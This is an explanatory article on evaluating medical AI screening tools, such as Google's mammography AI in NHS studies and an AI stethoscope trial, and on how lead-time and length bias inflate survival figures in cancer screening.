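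The opposing case has become stronger since then. In *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I*, Topol calls for using AI on every mammogram, largely because of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. CAD had no such trial behind it when American clinics adopted it. Modern systems also make far fewer false marks. Warren, Venton and colleagues counted 0.12 per mammogram in women without cancer in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), while an earlier British study of CAD had found 1.59 per case. Radiologists have much more reason to look at a mark when marks appear on about one normal mammogram in ten than when they appear on nearly all of them.

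Elmore was not persuaded, and warned in a comment on Topol's post that people tend to defer to a computer's output, especially if they see it before forming their own opinion. She added that adopting AI without rigorous evaluation risks repeating the failure of CAD. Newer software makes fewer false marks, which removes one of the main reasons CAD failed, so the old results are weak evidence about it. But researchers still need to find out what radiologists do with the marks, and the best evidence on that comes from a system made by Google.

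### Google's system, from the archive to live screening

Google's system first attracted wide attention in January 2020, when a study in *Nature* by Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues found that it did at least as well as British and American radiologists at predicting breast cancer from stored mammograms. The study also compared the AI with six American readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *Large Google Health study gives boost to breast AI* reproduces two of the cases, a cancer that the AI found and all six readers missed, and one that all six found and the AI missed. People and software make different mistakes, so using both might work better than using either alone.

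The National Health Service (NHS) in Britain is a natural place to try AI as a reader of mammograms, because two people read each one and replacing the second with AI could save a good deal of staff time. The NHS offers women aged 50 to 70 a mammogram every three years. If the two readers disagree, a further review, called arbitration, decides whether to recall the woman for tests. Some centres also hold arbitration when both readers want a recall.

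In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran an updated version of Google's system on stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services. Of the women diagnosed with breast cancer in the 39 months after the scan, the AI flagged 54.1% and the first human reader had flagged 43.7%. The AI's specificity was lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. It would therefore have flagged about 210 more women with cancer than the first reader did, and about 1,000 more without it.

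Both sensitivities look poor because the follow-up was so long. Of the 2,001 cancers, the screening services found only 876 at the time. Another 336 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due, and the remaining 789 were found at the next screen. Some of these later cancers may have been too small to see on the first mammogram, or may not have existed yet, so nobody could have found them all. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of those found at the next screen, which is the basis for saying that it could find breast cancer earlier.

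But even when the AI flagged a woman who was later diagnosed with cancer, it did not always mark the right spot. Among the flagged cancers that Kelly and colleagues could check, it had marked the actual lesion in 58% of interval cancers and 53% of those found at the next screening round. In the rest, it had marked something else, and a doctor following up that mark might well have found nothing.

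The researchers next ran the AI alongside live screening at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024. It processed 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. Its threshold for flagging a case was based on mammograms from around 2016 and was far too low. In the first weeks, the AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team raised the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, but the second was still nearly double the human rate.

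Newer equipment was probably part of the reason. In the archive study, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the older model. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016.

The AUC stayed at 0.98, almost the same as on comparable archive cases. The software ranked women by risk as well as before, but every score had drifted upwards, which AUC doesn't measure. A hospital using the archive threshold would have had two or three times as many recalls as it expected. A hospital that monitors its recall rate can correct this kind of error quickly, without waiting years to see who develops cancer. This is fortunate, because the London phase included only 73 women with cancer found at screening.

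### What arbitration did to the gain

The archive study compared the AI with individual readers. It estimated that replacing the second reader with AI would raise detection by about 18%, but this estimate did not include arbitration. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* quotes one of the researchers, Hutan Ashrafian, as saying that AI had never come closer to helping reduce breast cancer deaths in the NHS. The companion study by Warren and colleagues, published the same day, extended the simulation to include arbitration and got a very different result.

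Warren and colleagues used records from 45,602 women at two of the London centres. They kept the two original readers' decisions in the "human" arm and replaced the second reader's decision with the software's in the "AI" arm. They then asked 22 NHS readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate the 8,732 cases that needed it under each centre's normal rules. These readers could see the AI's marks on the images, as they would in a clinic. The table shows the share of women flagged by at least one reader before arbitration and the share recalled after it.

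| | Two human readers: flagged | Recalled | Human plus AI: flagged | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

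Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 70 more women with cancer than the human arm. After arbitration, the difference was 9 women, which is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that using AI as the second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

The arithmetic is simple. A cancer has to pass two tests before the woman gets a recall:

final sensitivity = share of cancers flagged × share of flagged cancers that arbitrators uphold

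Two human readers flagged 55.7% of the cancers, and 86% of those flags were upheld, which leaves 48% of all the cancers. For a human reader paired with AI, the figures were 65.4% and 75%, which leaves 49%. The AI pair flagged more cancers, but a smaller share of its flags were upheld because the extra cancers were ones that people find hard to see, and the arbitrators were also people. In the AI arm, they upheld only about a quarter of the flags on interval and next-round cancers.

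The arbitrators wrongly overruled the AI on 93 women who had or later developed cancer, but blaming them would be unfair because 96% of their rejections were correct. The other 2,307 women whose AI flags they rejected did not have or later develop cancer. Without arbitration, clinics would have recalled nearly 12% of healthy women instead of about 3%.

Some of the lost gain was also never real. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who looked carefully at the mark and saw normal tissue made a reasonable decision. The clearest missed opportunities were the 24 women in whom the AI had marked only the cancer. In most of the others, it had marked both the cancer and harmless areas.

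Earlier mammograms probably swayed the arbitrators as well. Three-quarters of the 93 women had previous images on file, which the readers could compare with the new ones but the AI did not use. If a suspicious area looks the same as it did three years ago, a reader usually finds that reassuring. The AI also did not explain its marks or show how confident it was. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

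The study succeeded by its own criteria. The AI arm was non-inferior to the human arm, meaning it was not worse by more than a preset margin of five percentage points. Total reading time fell by an estimated 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, even though arbitrations more than doubled at the first. The time saved is a good reason for a service short of radiologists to consider AI, but these results are not evidence that the AI will find cancers sooner.

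The same difficulty could be worse for software like REDMOD, which is meant to detect signs of disease that even experts can't see. A radiologist asked to confirm each flag by eye will reject the cases that make the software useful, but without that check, every false alarm leads to further tests.

Hospitals can reduce the loss by keeping both human readers and adding AI as an extra one that sends suspicious cases back for another look. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports that this method found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women in live use. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI used this way flagged 1,345 women, or 12.4% of those screened. Human reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, about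 one per 1,000 women screened.

Reviewers do sometimes accept what the AI shows them, but in GEMINI they turned down 96% of its flags. We can't tell from the 11 cancers how many others there were among the women they did not recall. This arrangement also gives up most of the saving in staff time, because two people still read every mammogram.

### An AI stethoscope in general practice

In breast screening, someone reviews every case the software flags, but in other settings a doctor may not use the software at all. The best test of this is TRICORDER, a British trial of an AI stethoscope that records heart sounds and a brief electrocardiogram to check for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and valve disease. *Triple Cardiovascular Disease Detection With an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (2026) notes that the algorithms had already performed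 well at detecting these conditions, so the trial tested what would happen when ordinary practices had the device.

A trial of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care randomised whole practices instead of individual patients. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports that 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients received the stethoscopes and training, while 109 practices with 851,242 patients carried on as usual. The main analysis was by intention to treat, so it compared everyone registered at the two sets of practices, whether or not a doctor used the device on them. That suits a health service deciding whether to buy stethoscopes, because it will also pay for those that doctors don't use.

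After 12 months, the practices with AI stethoscopes had not detected significantly more heart failure than those without them. Imperial BRC, a research centre that supported the trial, mentions this in *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* only after announcing that the device finds heart conditions faster and more often.

A Particle.news summary, *AI Stethoscope Speeds Detection of Three Heart Conditions in GP Trial*, reports more favourable results for the 12,725 patients whom doctors actually examined with the AI stethoscope. Within a year, they were 2.33 times as likely as patients at the control practices to be diagnosed with heart failure, 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease.

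These ratios probably overstate the device's effect. Doctors use a heart-failure detector when a patient seems likely to have heart failure, and such patients would have had more diagnoses even without it. Researchers can look for similar patients in the control practices, but medical records rarely include a doctor's hunch. Random assignment prevents this bias when comparing practices, but not when comparing patients.

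Even if the ratios were entirely due to the stethoscope, few patients benefited from it. The 12,725 make up only 1.8% of patients registered at the practices that had it. Suppose they would normally account for 10% of new heart failure diagnoses, which is a guess based on their having symptoms. Multiplying that share by 2.33 would raise total diagnoses by about 13%. A trial could miss that increase because practices vary a good deal in how many cases they find, so a useful device could still produce a null result.

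Particle.news also mentions limited long-term use and a high rate of false positives for heart failure. The two may be connected, since a doctor who has sent several healthy patients for blood tests and heart scans has less reason to keep using the device. Nicholas Peters, the trial's senior author, says in Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that too many effective innovations don't reach routine care. The stethoscope may be one of them, but a trial in which practices hardly used it can't confirm that it is effective.

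### Moving a scan up the queue

Some software changes only the order in which doctors read images, which avoids the problem of doctors ignoring it. For example, it moves suspicious new chest X-rays to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist eventually reads them all, so a false alarm does little more than delay the reading of another patient's X-ray.

Reordering scans can also save only the time a scan waits for a reader. Kelly and colleagues measured this wait for mammograms in London. The AI typically finished with a scan about 18 minutes after it was made, and the first human reader got to it after about two days. Perfect prioritisation would therefore have brought a typical reading forward by about two days. That would matter a great deal for a collapsed lung, but it is unlikely to change the outcome for a cancer that has been growing for years.

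Most of the delay in diagnosing a cancer may come after the image is read, while the patient waits for a CT scan, a biopsy and an appointment to discuss the results. If the next free CT appointment is three weeks away either way, reading a patient's chest X-ray sooner does not lead to an earlier diagnosis. Trials of AI-prioritised chest X-rays, such as LungIMPACT, therefore need to measure the time until diagnosis and treatment.

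## Lead-time bias

When a flag does lead to an earlier diagnosis, the patient gains lead time. Doctors want lead time because it lets them treat a cancer while treatment can still change its course. But survival is counted from diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis lengthens it even if the patient dies no later. Statisticians therefore have to subtract lead time from survival, since a longer survival figure alone isn't evidence that earlier treatment helped.

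Strictly, lead time runs from the date when doctors confirm a cancer found through screening, usually by biopsy, to the date when they would have diagnosed it without screening (Cheung, Hutton and Brettschneider, 2017, *Review of sojourn time calculation models used in breast cancer screening*). Researchers often start from the date of the scan instead, which slightly overstates lead time. In British breast screening, the median gap between scan and diagnosis was 17 days in 2013/14, so the difference matters little there.

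The end of the preclinical phase is less clearly defined. Some researchers place it when a patient could first notice symptoms, and others when a doctor makes the diagnosis. The time between these two points is probably longer for bowel cancer than for breast cancer, because bowel cancer symptoms such as constipation also occur in minor illnesses.

### One patient, then a hundred

Suppose a woman's pancreatic cancer causes symptoms on 1 January 2026, doctors diagnose it that day, and she dies 10 months later, on 1 November. Suppose instead that software had flagged a scan 475 days before that diagnosis, on 13 September 2024, and that doctors had confirmed the cancer at once but had no effective treatment. She would have survived for about 26 months after diagnosis instead of 10, but she would still have died on 1 November 2026, after spending about 16 more months knowing that she had cancer.

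Her survival has three parts:

survival from the earlier diagnosis = lead time + survival from the usual diagnosis + delay in death

Only a delay in death is a benefit, and in this example there is none. If treatment had extended the patient's life by three months, she would have survived for 28.6 months after the earlier diagnosis. A researcher who compared this with the usual 10 months would see an improvement of 18.6 months, and would need to know the lead time to work out that she had lived only three months longer.

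Now imagine offering the test to 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a cancer that follows exactly the same course.

| | Without the flag | With the flag |
|---|---|---|
| People diagnosed | 100 | 100 |
| Survival from diagnosis | 10 months | 25.6 months |
| Alive two years after diagnosis | 0% | 100% |
| Deaths from the cancer | 100 | 100 |
| Mortality among the 10,000 | 1% | 1% |

Two-year survival rises from 0 to 100% even though earlier detection doesn't prevent or delay any deaths. The change is this large because everyone has the same lead time and the two-year mark falls between 10 and 25.6 months. Five-year survival would be 0% in both columns.

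Lead-time bias does not affect death rates. In a randomised trial, researchers can also remove it from survival figures by measuring survival from randomisation instead of diagnosis, as *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* notes. Many screening studies have only survival data, though, so researchers have to estimate the lead time and remove it.

### The standard model

Researchers usually start by assuming that the length of the preclinical detectable phase follows an exponential distribution with mean m. The chance that a cancer's phase lasts longer than t years is then e^(−t/m). According to Cheung and colleagues, this distribution became standard after Walter and Day found that it fitted data from the Health Insurance Plan study in the United States better than two alternatives did.

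Under this model, the mean lead time at a single screen is also m. That may seem too long, because a screen usually falls partway through the phase and leaves only the rest of it as lead time. If every phase lasted exactly m years, the mean lead time would be m/2. But phases vary in length, and a screen on any given day is more likely to catch a cancer with a long one, which is the source of length bias. If cancers arise at a steady rate and the test can find them equally well throughout the phase, then for a phase of length S:

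mean lead time = mean of S² ÷ (2 × mean of S)

If the preclinical phase S, the period when screening can detect a cancer before symptoms appear, is exponentially distributed with mean m, then the mean of S² is 2m² and the mean lead time is m. This is because the cancers found at the screen have phases averaging 2m, and the screen falls, on average, halfway through the phase.

With an exponential distribution, a cancer that has been detectable for five years has the same expected time left as one that became detectable yesterday. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but is implausible for a growing tumour. Cheung and colleagues add that the model implies unrealistically long phases for some cancers, which last beyond the patient's death.

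The model also implies that a single screen can find few cancers many years early. According to Duffy and Parmar (2013), *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, a mammography screen would bring forward the diagnosis of 86% of cancers otherwise due for diagnosis in the first year after the screen, 48% of those due in the third year and 11% of those due in the eighth. These percentages fit a phase whose length is exponentially distributed with a mean of about 40 months.

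The pancreatic example is less extreme if lead times vary. If they followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 15.6 months, 41% of the patients would have lead times of more than 14 months and so survive more than two years after diagnosis. Two-year survival would rise from 0 to 41% without any change in the dates of death.

### Correcting survival for lead time

The simplest correction is to measure the screened group's survival at a later point. *Predicted long-term mortality reduction associated with the second round of breast screening* estimated survival for screen-detected cancers in an east of England programme at 124 months instead of 88, to allow for 36 months of lead time.

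Stephen Duffy and colleagues proposed a more refined method in 2008, and many later studies have used it. Suppose a woman is alive t years after screening found her cancer. Some of those years came before the date when symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. That portion is equal to her lead time, or to the whole of t if her symptoms would not have appeared yet. Under the exponential model, its average length is:

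expected extra time = (1 − e^(−λt)) ÷ λ

Here λ is 1 divided by the mean length of the preclinical phase. *Effect of Health Care Provider Delays on Short-Term Outcomes*, a study of bowel cancer, uses the formula with a mean of 4.86 years. A common choice for breast cancer in women in their fifties is 3.7 years. With that value, the correction subtracts 2.7 years from the recorded survival of a woman alive at five years and 3.5 years for a woman alive at ten.

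Schumann, Hadwiger and colleagues (2024, *Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany*) corrected for lead time in regional cancer registry data on women aged 50 to 69. Before correction, women whose cancers were found by mammography screening died at 23% of the rate of women diagnosed from symptoms, a hazard ratio of 0.23. Correcting for lead time raised the ratio to 0.36. Also adjusting for age and for tumour stage and grade raised it to 0.84, which left little of the original advantage.

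Adjusting for stage removes much of any real benefit of screening along with the bias, because it compares women whose cancers had reached the same stage, and screening is supposed to work by finding cancers at an earlier one. The 0.84 is therefore not a sound estimate of the effect of screening. *Explaining the difference in prognosis between screen-detected and symptomatic breast cancers*, an English study of 19,411 women, has the same problem. Lead time, tumour size and spread to the lymph nodes together explained all but 1 percentage point of the survival difference, but that could happen whether or not finding smaller tumours had saved lives.

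The result also depends on the assumed length of the preclinical phase. Schumann and colleagues tried two other published estimates. With phases of 2.5 to 3.1 years, the fully adjusted hazard ratio was 0.73. With a phase of 4.6 years, it was 0.90 and no longer statistically significant.

Lead time alone can make screening look much more beneficial. *Survival Benefits and Less Intensive Treatment for Women with Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (Edwards, Elder and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 report from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) on women aged 50 to 69 with breast cancer. Those diagnosed through the national screening programme had a 77% lower risk of dying from the disease than those who had never been screened. After correction for lead time, their risk was 57% lower. The correction raised the hazard ratio from 0.23 to 0.43, nearly doubling the screened women's relative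 risk, although the dates of their deaths had not changed.

AIHW's publications give different figures for this age group. Its second report puts the reduction at 69% before correction and 54% to 63% after correction for lead time and for differences between women who attend screening and those who don't. AIHW's press release on the first report gives 42%. The choice of lead times and correction factors probably explains some of the variation. The conclusion that lead time accounts for a substantial part of the apparent benefit is safer than any one of these percentages.

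Even a correct adjustment for lead time would not show how many deaths screening prevents. Edwards and colleagues estimate that, in the early randomised trials, inviting women to screening reduced their breast cancer deaths by about 20%. Some of the difference between 20% and 57% is expected, because the trials counted women who did not attend and cancers that screening missed. But some of it probably comes from length bias, overdiagnosis and the better general health of women who attend.

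Lead time matters less when patients live a long time after diagnosis. In a study with a median follow-up of 11.6 years, Edwards and colleagues subtracted 40 months from the survival of women with screen-detected cancers at a Melbourne breast service, and the hazard ratio rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. A patient with pancreatic cancer may live less than a year after a diagnosis from symptoms, so a lead time of 16 months could account for most of the recorded survival.

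### MOCCI

The Duffy correction needs an estimate of how long the preclinical phase lasts, which researchers usually take from another study. Minimizing Observed and Counterfactual Cancer Incidence (MOCCI), a method that Vratanar and Pohar Perme published in August 2026, estimates lead time from the screening programme's own effect on cancer incidence, the rate of new diagnoses.

A screening study may compare people who were invited to screening with people who were not. If screening brings diagnoses forward, the invited group should be diagnosed at younger ages and on earlier dates. It should also have more diagnoses during the study, because screening finds some cancers that would otherwise have caused symptoms only after the study ended, or never.

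The researchers first divide the uninvited group's cancers by calendar year and year of age, and calculate the incidence for each combination. Next, they choose a possible distribution of lead times and use it to move the invited group's screen-detected cancers to later dates, allowing for patients who would have died of something else first. This gives an estimate of the incidence the invited group would have had without screening. They then adjust the distribution until the estimate matches the uninvited group's incidence as closely as possible.

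Slovenia introduced breast screening region by region between 2008 and 2019, so researchers could estimate lead time by comparing 10,801 cancers in uninvited women with 4,285 in invited women, 2,894 of which were found by screening. They first assumed that every screen-detected cancer would eventually have caused symptoms, which gave a mean lead time of 3.8 years. They then allowed for cancers that would never have progressed, which they estimated were 30% of those found by screening. The mean lead time for the rest fell to 1.8 years (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.9).

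The second model fitted the data clearly better. The first accounted for cancers that would never have surfaced by lengthening the estimated lead time of every cancer. For a woman alive five years after diagnosis, the Duffy correction subtracts 2.8 years when the mean is 3.8 years and 1.7 years when it is 1.8. The estimates of 3.7 and 3.9 years in the main German analysis may be too long for the same reason, since models of this kind usually assume that all cancers progress.

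An earlier study of the Slovenian programme supports the shorter figure. Tomšič, Zadnik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the Slovenian Breast Cancer Screening Programme*, estimated each woman's lead time from her tumour's size and her screening history, using a model of tumour growth based on Swedish data. The median was 1.23 years, close to the 1.25-year median of an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.8 years, even though the two methods were quite different.

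Tomšič and colleagues also found a benefit after removing the lead time. Ten-year survival was 4.3 percentage points higher for patients invited to screening than for those not invited, which they estimate is equivalent to 22 deaths avoided per 100,000 women invited. They counted every cancer in both groups, including those in women who ignored the invitation, so the comparison is fairer than one between screen-detected and symptomatic cancers. The comparison still relies on statistical adjustment for differences between the regions that started screening early and those that started late.

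MOCCI assumes that all screen-detected cancers have the same distribution of lead times, can reliably estimate only about two parameters, and typically needs a few thousand cases in each group. Researchers can't use it on an archive study because no group was offered the AI. If a health service introduced a tool like REDMOD in some regions first, the other regions could provide the right comparison, but it would take years to collect enough pancreatic cancer cases.

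### When earlier treatment can still cure

Screening can't work without lead time. According to *Estimation of overdiagnosis using short-term trends and lead time estimates*, effective screening has to find substantial numbers of cancers years before symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. But as with the man diagnosed at 67, finding a cancer early saves a patient's life only if the cancer would otherwise have become incurable during the lead time. Increasing the lead time from 12 to 24 months would therefore save more lives only if some cancers become incurable during those extra 12 months.

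Earlier treatment can also help patients it can't cure. Chari, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Heuriskance*, point out that pancreatic cancer patients value the extra life chemotherapy can give them, and that people diagnosed late are often too ill for aggressive treatment. The paper argues for finding this cancer sooner. At diagnosis, about 85% of patients have tumours that surgeons can't remove. Five-year survival is 40% for localised disease and less than 3% when it has spread to distant organs.

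Their strongest evidence comes from 128 patients who had CT scans for other reasons before their cancer was diagnosed. Researchers reviewed these scans to judge whether a surgeon could have removed the visible tumours. They classed 80% as removable 6 to 12 months before diagnosis, 55% at 3 to 6 months before, and 15% at diagnosis. The earlier scans showed no distant spread.

Chari and colleagues also argue that the disease speeds up in the last four months before diagnosis, when most patients develop severe symptoms and lose muscle. Finding it before then could help more than one would expect from a few months' lead, because the patient would still be fit enough for surgery or strong chemotherapy. They therefore consider a lead time of four months or more clinically meaningful.

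This is good evidence that many pancreatic cancers become harder to remove in the year before diagnosis, but weaker evidence that removing them earlier would cure the patient, because a CT scan can't show small clusters of cancer cells in the liver. Even among patients with localised disease, about 60% die within five years. Some of them never have surgery, but in many others the cancer has presumably spread without being visible. The difference between 40% and 3% survival also includes some lead time, since doctors who find a cancer while it is localised have probably found it earlier in its course.

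Experiments in mice suggest that pancreatic cancer can begin to spread before a tumour is visible. In a 2012 study in *Cell*, Andrew Rhim and colleagues labelled pancreatic cells in mice genetically engineered to develop the cancer. Some of these cells entered the bloodstream and reached the liver before the researchers could find cancer in the pancreas under a microscope. If the same happens in people, removing the pancreas at the first visible sign of cancer could be too late. But many cells that escape never grow into new tumours, and a cancer engineered to develop within a mouse's lifetime may not spread at the same stage as human cancer.

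Genetic evidence from patients is more encouraging. In a 2010 *Nature* paper, Shinichi Yachida and colleagues compared mutations in the original tumours and metastases of seven people who had died of pancreatic cancer. They estimated that more than ten years passed between the first mutation and the first cancer cell, and at least five more before the cancer could spread. The patients died an average of two years after that. This leaves many years in which surgery could cure the disease, but today's scans show nothing for nearly all of that time.

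If the two-year estimate holds for the woman diagnosed in January 2026, her cancer became able to spread 24 months before her death, or 14 months before her diagnosis. The software flagged her scan 15.6 months before diagnosis, so surgery on the day of the flag might have cured her, but surgery two months later might not have. An average from seven patients can't give the exact date for any one person, and a cancer that can spread has not necessarily done so. Still, the margin of 1.6 months is small enough for any delay after the flag to matter.

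### Why 475 days is an upper limit

REDMOD's 475 days would all be lead time only if doctors could confirm the cancer on the day of the flag. Breast screening can come close to same-day confirmation because doctors usually have a visible abnormality to biopsy. After a REDMOD flag, doctors would probably have to wait for a mass to appear. Chari and colleagues stress that doctors need to see a lesion on imaging before they can proceed to a diagnosis.

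Suppose that a mass becomes visible nine months before the usual diagnosis and that doctors repeat the scan every six months. The nine-month figure is invented but consistent with the CT evidence. On average, a scan will find the mass three months after it becomes visible. The lead time is then about six months, minus the time needed for a biopsy, and the patient has spent almost ten months under surveillance since the flag.

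Better ordinary care would shorten the lead time further. If more doctors ordered scans for patients with new diabetes and weight loss, they would diagnose some of these cancers sooner without AI. Claims about breast cancer scores that rise up to ten years before diagnosis need the same caution, because surgeons can't remove a tumour until it can be located.

A lead time of six months would exceed the four months that Chari and colleagues consider meaningful, and a surgeon might well judge the tumour removable. But by Yachida's average, the cancer would have been able to spread for eight months by the time it was detected.

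## Length bias

Length bias occurs because slow-growing disease stays detectable for longer, so a test is more likely to find it than fast-growing disease. This is separate from lead-time bias, which comes from measuring a patient's survival from an earlier date. Subtracting every patient's exact lead time would therefore not remove length bias.

### One-year and four-year tumours

Suppose that 100 fast tumours and 100 slow ones become detectable in a population each year. The fast ones cause symptoms after one year and the slow ones after four. If everyone has a scan on the same day, the tumours still without symptoms will be the 100 fast ones that became detectable in the past year and the 400 slow ones from the past four years. The scan therefore finds four slow tumours for each fast one, although both kinds arise equally often.

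In general, the chance that a single screen falls within a tumour's preclinical phase is proportional to the length of that phase. Berry (2008), in *The screening mammography paradox*, compares this to seeing a shooting star, which is more likely to be one with a long arc. The mathematics goes back to a 1969 paper by Marvin Zelen and M. Feinleib, whose first page Hanley, Liu and Saarela (2016) reproduce in a talk on modelling screening. Zelen restated the result in a chapter of Nikulin, Commenges and Huber's *Probability, Statistics and Modelling in Public Health* (2006). If q(t) is the distribution of phase lengths among all tumours and m is its mean, the distribution among tumours found by one screen is:

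f(t) = t × q(t) ÷ m

The mean phase among the tumours found is then:

m × (1 + C²)

Here C is the standard deviation of the phase lengths divided by their mean. In the example, the mean is 2.5 years and the standard deviation is 1.5 years, so C is 0.6 and the detected tumours have phases averaging 3.4 years. If all phases were equally long, C would be 0 and there would be no length bias. When phase lengths follow an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean, so C is 1 and the mean phase among detected tumours is twice the population mean.

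Regular screening weakens length bias. With a perfect scan every two years, a programme would catch all the slow tumours and half of the fast ones, so a slow tumour would be twice as likely to be caught. The other fast tumours would begin and cause symptoms between scans, and these are called interval cancers. *Assessing the impact of early detection biases on breast cancer survival* (Roso-Llorach, Forné and colleagues, 2014) simulated the lives of 100,000 Catalan women. For tumours arising after age 50, the detectable phase before symptoms averaged about four years. With mammograms every two years from age 50, the mean was 5.2 years for cancers found by screening and 1.2 years for interval cancers.

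### Longer survival with no benefit

A tumour that grows slowly before diagnosis will probably grow slowly afterwards. Suppose that treatment makes no difference, and that patients with fast-growing tumours die two years after symptoms appear and those with slow-growing tumours die after eight.

| | All tumours | Tumours found by one scan |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are slow | 50% | 80% |
| Mean survival from symptoms | 5.0 years | 6.8 years |
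| Mean lead time | none | 1.7 years |
| Mean survival from diagnosis | 5.0 years | 8.5 years |

Patients whose tumours the scan finds appear to survive 3.5 years longer, although nobody's date of death has changed. Lead time accounts for 1.7 years of this difference and length bias for the other 1.8.

Adjusting for stage doesn't solve the problem, because two tumours of the same size and stage can grow at different speeds. Berry found in earlier work that breast cancers detected by screening had a better outlook than others even after such adjustments. He warned reporters that this didn't show screening worked, but one still wrote an article headlined "Mammograms Boost Survival Odds".

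Berry considers length bias more important than lead-time bias, at least in breast cancer, but the Catalan simulation suggests the reverse. When Roso-Llorach and colleagues assumed that screening had no benefit, lead time added more than four years to median survival, while length bias added one to three years, depending on how strongly they linked a tumour's speed before symptoms to survival afterwards. With no link, length bias added almost nothing. They had no data to test the strength of this link, and the strongest they tried was a rank correlation of only 0.2, so Berry could still be right.

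Counting deaths among everyone in a randomised trial avoids length bias, because each group starts with about the same mix of fast and slow tumours.

### Healthier people

Length bias is separate from the bias caused by healthier people being more likely to choose screening. It would arise even if everyone attended screening and was equally healthy.

Deaths from unrelated causes can reveal the difference in health between people who attend screening and people who decline it. In the 1960s, the Health Insurance Plan trial in New York invited about 31,000 women to breast screening, and roughly a third declined. According to the textbook *Statistics* by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 38 per 1,000 of those who declined died of causes other than breast cancer within five years, compared with 21 per 1,000 of those who attended. Mammograms don't prevent these deaths, so the women who attended must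 have been healthier to begin with. In the control group, which the trial did not invite, the figure was 28 per 1,000, about the same as for all the invited women. Comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited therefore removes this bias.

### Mammograms from six years earlier

Archive studies make length bias worse. Suppose researchers collect scans taken two years before patients in the example developed symptoms. None of the fast tumours was detectable then, so AI could find only slow ones. If instead the lengths of the detectable phase before symptoms are exponentially distributed with a mean of four years, only 22% of cancers diagnosed from symptoms were detectable six years earlier, and the detectable phases of those cancers last ten years on average.

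*Artificial Intelligence Detection Scores in Screening Mammography for Early Breast Cancer Alerts* (2026) is a good example. It was behind June's headlines about AI breast cancer scores that rise up to ten years before diagnosis. Sarah Hickman and colleagues ran three commercial systems on 88,963 mammograms from 31,394 people in four regions of Sweden. Of these people, 12,072 were diagnosed with breast cancer, a far higher proportion than in ordinary screening, so the researchers resampled the data to give a realistic cancer rate of 1%. They set each system to flag 10% of people without cancer, a specificity of 90%.

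The table gives the highest figure among the three systems at each time point. The two-year figure comes from RSNA's *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance*. The last column estimates the share of later cancers in which the software detected a real signal, assuming it flagged the rest at the same 10% rate as people without cancer.

| Years before diagnosis | Later cancers flagged | Ratio to the 10% without cancer | Flagged beyond chance |
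|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.0% | 1.7 | 8% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 2.5 | 17% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 3.9 | 33% |

Fredrik Strand, the senior author, told RSNA that about 20% of breast cancers show signs visible to AI around six years before diagnosis. That figure is not adjusted for chance, which would account for about half of it. Among 1,000 women, 10 of whom would be diagnosed six years later, the software would flag 2 of the 10 and 99 of the others. Picking 101 women at random would include, on average, one of the 10.

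Everyone in the study had attended screening, so a difference in health between attenders and non-attenders can't explain the higher scores. That difference would matter if someone later compared the survival of flagged patients with that of all breast cancer patients, including non-attenders.

### A tumour or a raised risk

A high score six years before diagnosis could mean that the software is detecting a small tumour, which a doctor might then find and treat sooner. It could also mean that the breast has features that make cancer more likely, such as dense tissue, but no tumour yet. In that case the software has predicted a cancer rather than detected one, and the six years aren't lead time.

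The flagging rates don't show which is happening. If the detectable phase lasts four years on average, 22% of cancers were detectable six years before diagnosis and 8% ten years before, so tumours alone could account for all the flags beyond those expected by chance. If it lasts 1.8 years, as the Slovenian estimate suggests, those figures fall to 4% and 0.4%, and most of the early flags reflect something else, unless the software can detect tumours well before radiologists can.

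Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study*, reports that five to six years before diagnosis the three AI systems had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.64, against 0.57 for breast density, a known risk factor. One to two years before diagnosis, the AI systems reached 0.72 to 0.76, against 0.62 for density. The AI was thus only slightly better than density in the earlier period and much better close to diagnosis, as one would expect if it was increasingly detecting tumours.

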